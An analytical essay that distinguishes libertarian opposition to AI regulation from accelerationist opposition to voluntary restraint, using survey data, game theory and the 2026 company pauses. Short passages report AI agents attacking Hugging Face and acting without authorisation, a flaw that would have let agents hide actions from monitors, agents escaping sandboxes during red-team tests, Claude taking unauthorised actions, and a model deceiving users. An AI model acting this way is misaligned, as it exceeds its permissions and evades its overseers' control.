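On 31 January 2024, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons held a hearing on Bill C-27, which covered AI and personal data. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, asked two witnesses for a yes or no answer on effective accelerationism. She described it as the "mantra" of Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that "we should all leave AI to be self-regulated by industry". One witness answered "Absolutely no" and the other asked for wider consultation, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

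Rempel Garner's description fits a libertarian better than an accelerationist. An industry that regulates itself may decide to slow down, and Andreessen's manifesto names "risk management" as an enemy. If every frontier developer freely adopted a strict scaling policy and kept to it, the industry would be regulating itself, but Andreessen could still object that people were dying during the delay. Rempel Garner was out of time and plainly being sarcastic, so it would be unfair to treat her remark as a considered definition.

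Even critics with more time have disagreed about what accelerationists believe. Meyer calls Andreessen's manifesto both "effective-accelerationist" and a defence of "libertarian capitalism". *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) puts Andreessen among people who feel entitled to force their future on everyone else and who expect AI to bring about authoritarian government.

Metcalf is right that wanting faster AI doesn't commit anyone to liberty. But he offers little evidence that accelerationists in general want to use force. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel as saying in 2010 that technology might let someone "unilaterally change the world" without continually convincing people. Metcalf takes this to mean imposing unpopular views on the public. An inventor who sells something people choose to buy can also change the world without persuading voters, and libertarians wouldn't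 object to that.

### Shared words, opponents and money

Libertarians and accelerationists both complain about having to ask permission. When Thierer defends permissionless innovation, he means innovation without having to ask public authorities for permission. An engineer waiting for her company's safety committee to approve her model also needs permission, but from her employer, who owns the model.

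"Self-regulation" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the state leaves an industry alone, or that a company limits itself. Vass Bednar, who ran a public policy programme at McMaster University, distinguished the two at the same Canadian hearing. In the House of Commons of Canada transcript, she opposes "prolonged self-regulation" and blames much of the lack of regulation on the American doctrine of permissionless innovation. She acknowledges that firms often have their own policies, but says it is time for Canada to formalize where the bar is set. She objected that no law backed the companies' policies, whereas someone who objects to restraint would object to the policies themselves.

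The groups also have the same opponents. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, some people began describing the whole AI debate as a contest between effective accelerationists and effective altruists. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear advanced AI.) Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls this framing a trap, because there are far more than two sides. Anyone who accepts it has to count libertarians who oppose AI laws as accelerationists.

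The essay's account of effective accelerationism is more precise than Rempel Garner's. According to the essay, the core belief is that going as fast as possible is "the only ethical choice". By that standard, a company that voluntarily slowed down would be acting unethically.

Political money makes the groups harder to tell apart. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors who include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the PAC backed primary candidates in both parties who opposed a patchwork of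 state AI rules. The group praised one congressman it supported for his leadership on a "pro-growth technology agenda".

A single donation can support both the libertarian cause of opposing state rules and the accelerationist cause of growth. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which follows campaign finance, told Scripps News that he thought the spending depended mainly on whether a politician would "build a data center or deregulate AI". Those aims could conflict. If a governor seized farmland for a data centre, someone who only wanted more computing power could be pleased, while a follower of Rothbard would be appalled.

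Campaign donations are also poor evidence of whether a donor objects to voluntary restraint, because candidates run for offices that make laws. Brockman helped fund the campaign against stricter regulation, and in September 2026 his company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't tell from his donations whether he thought the cancellation was a mistake.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Many were already in safe seats and had little record on AI, so their victories are weak evidence that voters share either objection.

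### What technology founders believe about regulation

Opposing regulation doesn't make someone a libertarian. The best evidence is a survey that Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra report in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017 they tried to reach 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a technology industry database. They received 691 replies (16%) and excluded 88 from people who were neither US citizens nor US residents. They also surveyed political donors and the general public for comparison.

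They asked whether people would want a government that was limited to the armed forces and the police and left everyone free to earn what they could. This is close to Nozick's minimal state. They also asked people to choose among four combinations of regulation and redistribution, where redistribution meant taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes.

| Share of each group | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
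|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the minimal state | 23.5% | 5.1% | 68.4% | 43.8% | 62.5% |
| No tight regulation, but redistribution | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Both | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
| Tight regulation, but no redistribution | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |

About 79% of the founders opposed tight regulation, and roughly three quarters of those opponents wanted the state to tax the wealthy for social programmes. Rothbard would have called such taxation aggression. Yet Stanford Graduate School of Business, introducing an interview with two of the researchers, says that on regulation the founders "look more like libertarians". The comparison is accurate for regulation, but a reader could easily think it describes the founders' politics in general.

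The founders' views on regulation don't seem to come only from self-interest either. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists were unfair.

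The question about the minimal state is a crude measure. Almost 44% of Democrats in the public agreed with the idea, but about 90% of the same group chose an answer that included redistribution, so many people must have agreed with two incompatible positions. The survey also took place years before effective accelerationism existed and had no questions about companies that hold back their own products. It shows that people can be hostile to regulation without holding a libertarian philosophy, but not how many founders would object to a scaling policy.

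### Offering a voluntary policy as a compromise

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would make every frontier developer wait 90 days before releasing a model. A safety campaigner offers to drop the bill if all the developers promise to wait 90 days voluntarily, and expects this to satisfy the critics. Anyone who accepted Rempel Garner's description of effective accelerationism would expect the same.

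Suppose a campaigner drops a bill that would punish companies for releasing a model before a 90-day wait, and the companies wait 90 days voluntarily. This fully meets the libertarian's objection, since nobody faces a penalty. The accelerationist gains almost nothing, because people still go without each model for 90 days. If the campaigner instead kept the bill but cut the wait to 10 days, people would get each model 80 days sooner, which the accelerationist wants. The libertarian would still object, because the state would still punish companies that released a model early.

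The accelerationist does have one reason to prefer the promise, since companies can break or revise it. Anthropic has rewritten its own policy more than once. But the offer then appeals to him only to the extent that he expects the promise to fail, and the campaigner presumably makes it because she expects the developers to wait.

### Treating libertarians as opponents of company safety policies

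Meyer summarises Andreessen's manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism and a tirade against "collectivism, institutions, and risk management". The summary is fair, but it could leave the impression that libertarians dislike risk management. Libertarianism gives them no reason to object when a company manages its own risks. Meyer was not writing about scaling policies, so his summary only illustrates how someone could come to think that libertarians oppose them.

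Election coverage can also merge the two objections. NDTV Profit describes Public First, a political group that opposed Leading the Future in several races, as "Pro-AI safety", and Leading the Future as "anti-regulation". One label concerns safety and the other regulation, so a donor who gave to Leading the Future because he wanted fewer state laws might approve of every safeguard in Anthropic's scaling policy and still appear in this coverage as an opponent of safety.

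Anthropic would have lost allies if it had treated all libertarian opponents of AI regulation as opponents of company safety policies. The Cato Institute opposes much of the AI regulation Anthropic wants, but it joined a court brief supporting the company when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude. Londoño, who works at Cato, has also welcomed a voluntary accord on outside audits.

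### Using the language of liberty against a private choice

Accelerationists can make the reverse mistake and object to a company's own decision as if it took away someone's freedom. Blaze Media wrote in a 2026 headline that America "doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build". Amodei is a private citizen who can't forbid anyone outside his company to build anything. The headline makes more sense as a reply to his request for laws, which could bind other people, so it only partly illustrates the mistake.

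Verdon came closer in the 2023 conversation with Andreessen. He told developers to stop neutering their models and called for an end to regulating who can do what. The first demand was about choices the developers had made themselves. A company that trains its model to refuse some requests serves users who want those answers less well, but it doesn't threaten them.

The accelerationist could reply that freedom means being able to do things, and that a person can do more with a powerful model than without one. Many people use the word this way, but Hayek and Nozick do not, with good reason. If a user is less free whenever a company declines to give him something useful, then he is also less free when a bakery closes for the weekend. A right to the model would also have to override the company's right to its own property, which is hard to defend on free-market grounds.

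Accelerationists can object to the company's decision without claiming that it violates anyone's freedom. They can say that it will do a great deal of harm and ask the company to reconsider. They would then have to defend an estimate of the harm, whereas a charge of violated freedom might seem to settle the matter without one.

### The exchange between David Sacks and Jack Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark discussed being "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. According to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, he argued that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", and that the world had to acknowledge the danger before it could learn to tame AI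 and live with it.

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him saying that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei had rebutted the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had taken Anthropic's side.

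Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain laws that would help it against start-ups. Clark responded by discussing whether Anthropic got along with the administration, but a company can agree with the White House on most subjects and still use fear to get such laws.

Sacks's post contains three claims. The first, "fear-mongering", accuses Clark of exaggerating the danger. Sacks would have to support that with evidence about AI, and he could make the same accusation against someone who wanted no laws at all. The other two, "regulatory capture" and the "state regulatory frenzy", are about legislation, and The Decoder reports that the allegations centred on Anthropic's position on American AI laws. Sacks did not mention the company's scaling policy.

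Sacks did not himself make the mistake of calling a company's internal policy regulatory capture. He used the phrase in reply to an essay about fear, but someone who repeats it may come to apply it to anything Anthropic does about safety, including its rules for its own models.

The charge of regulatory capture can't apply to a company's voluntary rules alone, because capture requires a regulation. A company that delays its own model under those rules also gives its rivals time to catch up.

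Lobbying is a much better target. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, a committee that supports candidates who favour more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A critic who suspects the company of wanting rules that suit it has good reason to ask what the $40 million was for, but would still have to show that the rules would favour Anthropic over smaller companies. That is difficult with a law like California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

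A more careful critic might say that the scaling policy was part of the lobbying from the start. Anthropic hoped others would copy the policy, and legislatures later did. A company that writes the first draft of a rule already knows how to comply with it, and its rivals still have to learn how.

This is a reasonable suspicion, and if it is right, the policy is evidence of a plan to capture regulation. But the capture would happen when lawmakers adopted a rule that favoured Anthropic. If every legislature had ignored the policy, Anthropic would have had the expense of following it without gaining any protection from competition. A critic can therefore oppose the law without opposing the policy. Sacks himself took roughly this position in September 2026, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought their models were dangerous, but not to ask for regulations in exchange.

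### When the same people hold both objections

One possible defense of merging the two objections is that largely the same people make both. Andreessen wrote the manifesto, helps fund Leading the Future and often attacks AI regulation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that he and Horowitz contributed $116 million during the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. A politician whom that money helps defeat has little reason to care which objection motivated the spending.

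Merging the two objections is reasonable for some purposes. A legislator who wants to know how many colleagues will vote against a bill can count everyone who dislikes it, whatever their reasons. A journalist can accurately write that Andreessen dislikes both AI regulation and delay.

The defence is much weaker when nobody is proposing a law. The votes against last year's bill are a bad guide to who will object to a company's voluntary scaling policy, because some of the people who cast them would defend the company's right to publish it. The votes would also mislead a government that planned to order a reluctant company to release a model, because some people who voted with the accelerationists would side with the company.

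It is also unclear how large the overlap is. Nobody seems to have surveyed opponents of AI regulation about whether a company does wrong by slowing down voluntarily. The 2017 survey is a reason not to guess, since most technology founders opposed tight regulation but their other political views were not what that would suggest. Andreessen prominently makes both objections, but he is unusually rich and writes a great deal, so he may not be typical.

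Even a person who holds both objections has to choose between them when they conflict. Andreessen's donations are good evidence that he wants fewer state AI laws, but little evidence of whether he thinks Anthropic should drop its self-imposed 14-day wait, or of what he would want the government to do if the company refused.

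## Whether the difference survives if voluntary restraint cannot last

A libertarian's tolerance of Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little practical difference if competition soon forces Anthropic to end the wait. Suppose any company that holds back loses customers and staff to companies that don't. Every company will then develop AI as fast as it can unless the law stops it, and a critic who rules out such a law will get the fast development that Andreessen wants. If so, the two objections differ in theory but lead to the same outcome.

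Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in. Miotti and Wasil, who campaigned for strict regulation, had reached a similar view much earlier. They argued in *Taking control* (2023) that voluntary scaling policies would fail, partly because a company could drop its policy when a rival looked dangerous. They wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, which they thought would end the race.

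### A game between two companies

The argument is easiest to examine as a game in which two companies each decide whether to hold back or race. The table shows one company's payoffs in invented units, and the other company's payoffs are the same.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 3 | 1 |
| The company races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

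A law against racing would leave both companies better off. This is one innocent explanation for why Amodei and Altman say they want to slow down but also ask for legislation.

The result depends on the companies choosing only once. If they choose again with each new model, a company can hold back for as long as its rival does, and race from then on if the rival ever races. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a company values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Holding back in every round is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Racing brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when

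3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

Two patient companies could therefore hold back without any law, but only if each could see what the other was doing and expected another round. A company that thinks the first to automate AI research will win permanently has a *d* close to zero. Restraint is also harder with five companies than with two, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree, even leaving aside antitrust law.

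### Making the racing company pay

Liability can change the result even if the companies choose only once. Suppose that a company that races has to pay its victims *L* on average, and that a company that holds back does no damage. Racing then brings 4 − *L* against a rival that holds back and 2 − *L* against one that races. Holding back brings 3 and 1, so it is the better choice in both cases when *L* is greater than 1.

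Liability suits libertarians, and Hanson and Buterin both prefer it to regulation. A company doesn't need permission to train a model, and no official decides how fast it may go. A court acts only after someone has been harmed, so liability also avoids Nozick's problem of how much risk justifies a prohibition.

Current law may already allow more liability than anyone has tried to impose. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. But racing is not in itself an offence. Under the rule Amodei favours, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so victims would have to show that its haste had made it careless.

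The most obvious difficulty is the one Dean Ball raised, that damages can exceed what a company owns. Let *p* be the extra chance of a disaster if the company races, *q* the chance that victims can prove the company caused it, *D* the damage and *A* the most the company can pay. Then

*L* = *p* × *q* × min(*D*, *A*)

Suppose each unit in the game is worth $10 billion, racing adds a 1 in 100 chance of the $5 trillion cyberattack in his example, and victims can always prove the cause. The expected damage is $50 billion, so a company that could pay in full would face an *L* of 5 and hold back. A company worth $800 billion, Ball's figure for Anthropic, could pay no more than that, so its expected payment is $8 billion, *L* is 0.8, and it races.

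Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts its value at around $1.3 trillion. That would raise *L* to 1.3, just enough to make the company hold back. But a company can't pay victims with its market value, and the shares would probably collapse after such an attack.

If the victims could prove the cause only half the time, *L* would fall to 0.65 even at the higher valuation. Proof will often be difficult, because a criminal may use several companies' models to plan one attack, and the company that runs a model usually has the best records of what it did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations may not have known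 about it. The article also reports that outside evaluators found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If agents had used it, even OpenAI might have been unable to determine what they did.

Liability is no help if a disaster leaves nobody to sue or to collect damages. According to Miotti and Wasil, Amodei in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. Human extinction, the worst outcome, would add nothing to *L* because no court would be left to award damages. The company's executives would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but each may think a rival would run the same risk anyway.

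### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, which is the best evidence that competition can lead a company to abandon a promise of restraint. The previous version of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still included the promise. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

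The company blames "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also gave reasons more specific to its own policy when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need were probably impossible for any one company to put in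 place alone. The research organisation RAND had reported that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". That is very close to the reasoning in the game. In its published argument, which differs slightly, Anthropic says that a lone pause could make the world less safe as well as cost the company money. This is a real objection to restraint from a company that supports slowing down, but it applies only to a developer that holds back alone, so it is much narrower than Andreessen's.

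Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The original promise was arguably weaker than it sounded because, as Miotti and Wasil had pointed out, a company that dropped its policy in response to a dangerous rival would decide for itself which rivals were dangerous.

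Version 3.0 still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained it at least as well.

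A company that keeps the promise to match careful competitors gives up the chance to get a payoff of 4 by racing against a cautious rival. If both companies made the promise and could see each other holding back, both would hold back. But Anthropic's promise applies only if all competitors are careful, so one careless developer is enough to release the company from it.

By July 2026, Anthropic had added in version 3.4 of the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A promise to consider pausing is a weak constraint, and the company's later actions are a better test.

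### What the pauses of 2026 can show

Although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, it held back training twice before the end of the year. OpenAI also paused twice and cancelled a release.

| Company and date | What prompted the decision | What the company held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold | One stage of training on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the training stage |
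| Anthropic, summer | Claude took unauthorised actions during tests | Some training, and work on new product features | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety tests | The model's October release | The company cancelled the release |
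| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

In the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents reached the live internet, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found before it started training again.

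These pauses are weak evidence against the game. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have owed a victim compensation and was reportedly under federal investigation. It therefore had more to lose by continuing at full speed, which amounts to a rise in *L*, and a company in the game would also hold back if *L* rose above 1. The pauses were also short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

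OpenAI gave up a whole release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that deceives its users and oversteps its tasks may also be a bad product, so OpenAI could have had commercial reasons to cancel it even if no one had been worried about safety.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as a response to pressure, because by Amodei's account no incident had prompted it. Six weeks is also a substantial delay in an industry where, as Amodei noted, leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). In the game, a company that holds back alone should suffer for it, but Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

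If investors decided that caution was good for Anthropic's business, the payoffs in the game are wrong, but one morning's trading is weak evidence that they did. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and investors may simply have been relieved to hear of no incident. The company could also afford to wait. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares eleven days earlier, and that smaller research projects continued, making up for part of the lost time.

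OpenAI didn't publicly try to take advantage of Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, though a company can do that without slowing down. As of early December 2026, the delay has not ended, and Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The year's record counts against the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible, since companies held back for days or weeks, once without an accident to prompt them. But it is no evidence that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals caught up. Amodei doesn't seem to expect that either, because he announced the delay in an essay asking Congress to bind everyone.

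### Reputation, insurance, certification and bonds

Reputation can change the payoffs too, as liability does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. If a good reputation is worth *R* to a company that holds back, *R* works just like *L*, and holding back becomes the better choice once *R* exceeds 1.

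The only evidence here is Amodei's own account of his recruiting. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. A practice that requires little sacrifice from a rival is also much easier to spread this way than a six-week delay. Amodei admits that the tactic works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

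An insurer could make a company pay now for the risk of a distant lawsuit by charging it more if it raced. But a company that does not expect to lose a lawsuit has little need for insurance, and neither an insurer nor Anthropic could cover $5 trillion in damage. There seems to be no public case of an insurer persuading a frontier developer to slow down.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the private evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Private inspectors can therefore find problems a company has missed, but may end up relying on the company's own account of whether it fixed them.

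Karpf doubts that inspection can work without the state. He points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are there only because governments require them. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers around him earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

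A developer could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it raced. Rothbard would enforce the bond, though he would not enforce a bare promise. A bond worth more than 1 would have the same effect on the developer's choice as *L*, and the developer would have consented to it. However, a developer that posted a bond alone would be committing itself to a payoff of 1 if its rival raced, so it has good reason to wait until the rival posts one too.

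### The same effect for different reasons

Suppose none of this is enough, and every company races unless a statute stops it. A strict follower of Rothbard who still opposes the statute then helps bring about the race that Andreessen wants. For a legislator who cares only about how fast AI will advance, the two positions are equivalent. The libertarian should admit this, and if he knows that companies won't hold back, he can't answer worries about a disaster by saying that they are free to do so.

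The libertarian's reasons still differ from the accelerationist's. People who oppose a ban on alcohol usually expect some people to drink too much, without favouring drunkenness. The libertarian can likewise oppose the statute and expect a race while thinking the race is a mistake, whereas the accelerationist thinks the race is good for people.

The difference has practical effects as soon as something changes the payoffs. If courts awarded enough in damages to push *L* above 1, both companies would hold back, and the libertarian would get the outcome he hoped for by a means he accepts. The accelerationist would object to the damages as much as to a statute, because people would wait just as long for each model. If Anthropic's competitors all went bankrupt, it could withhold a model for a year without losing customers to them. The libertarian would have no objection, but the accelerationist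 would object more than he does now, because no rival would be left to offer a model in the meantime.
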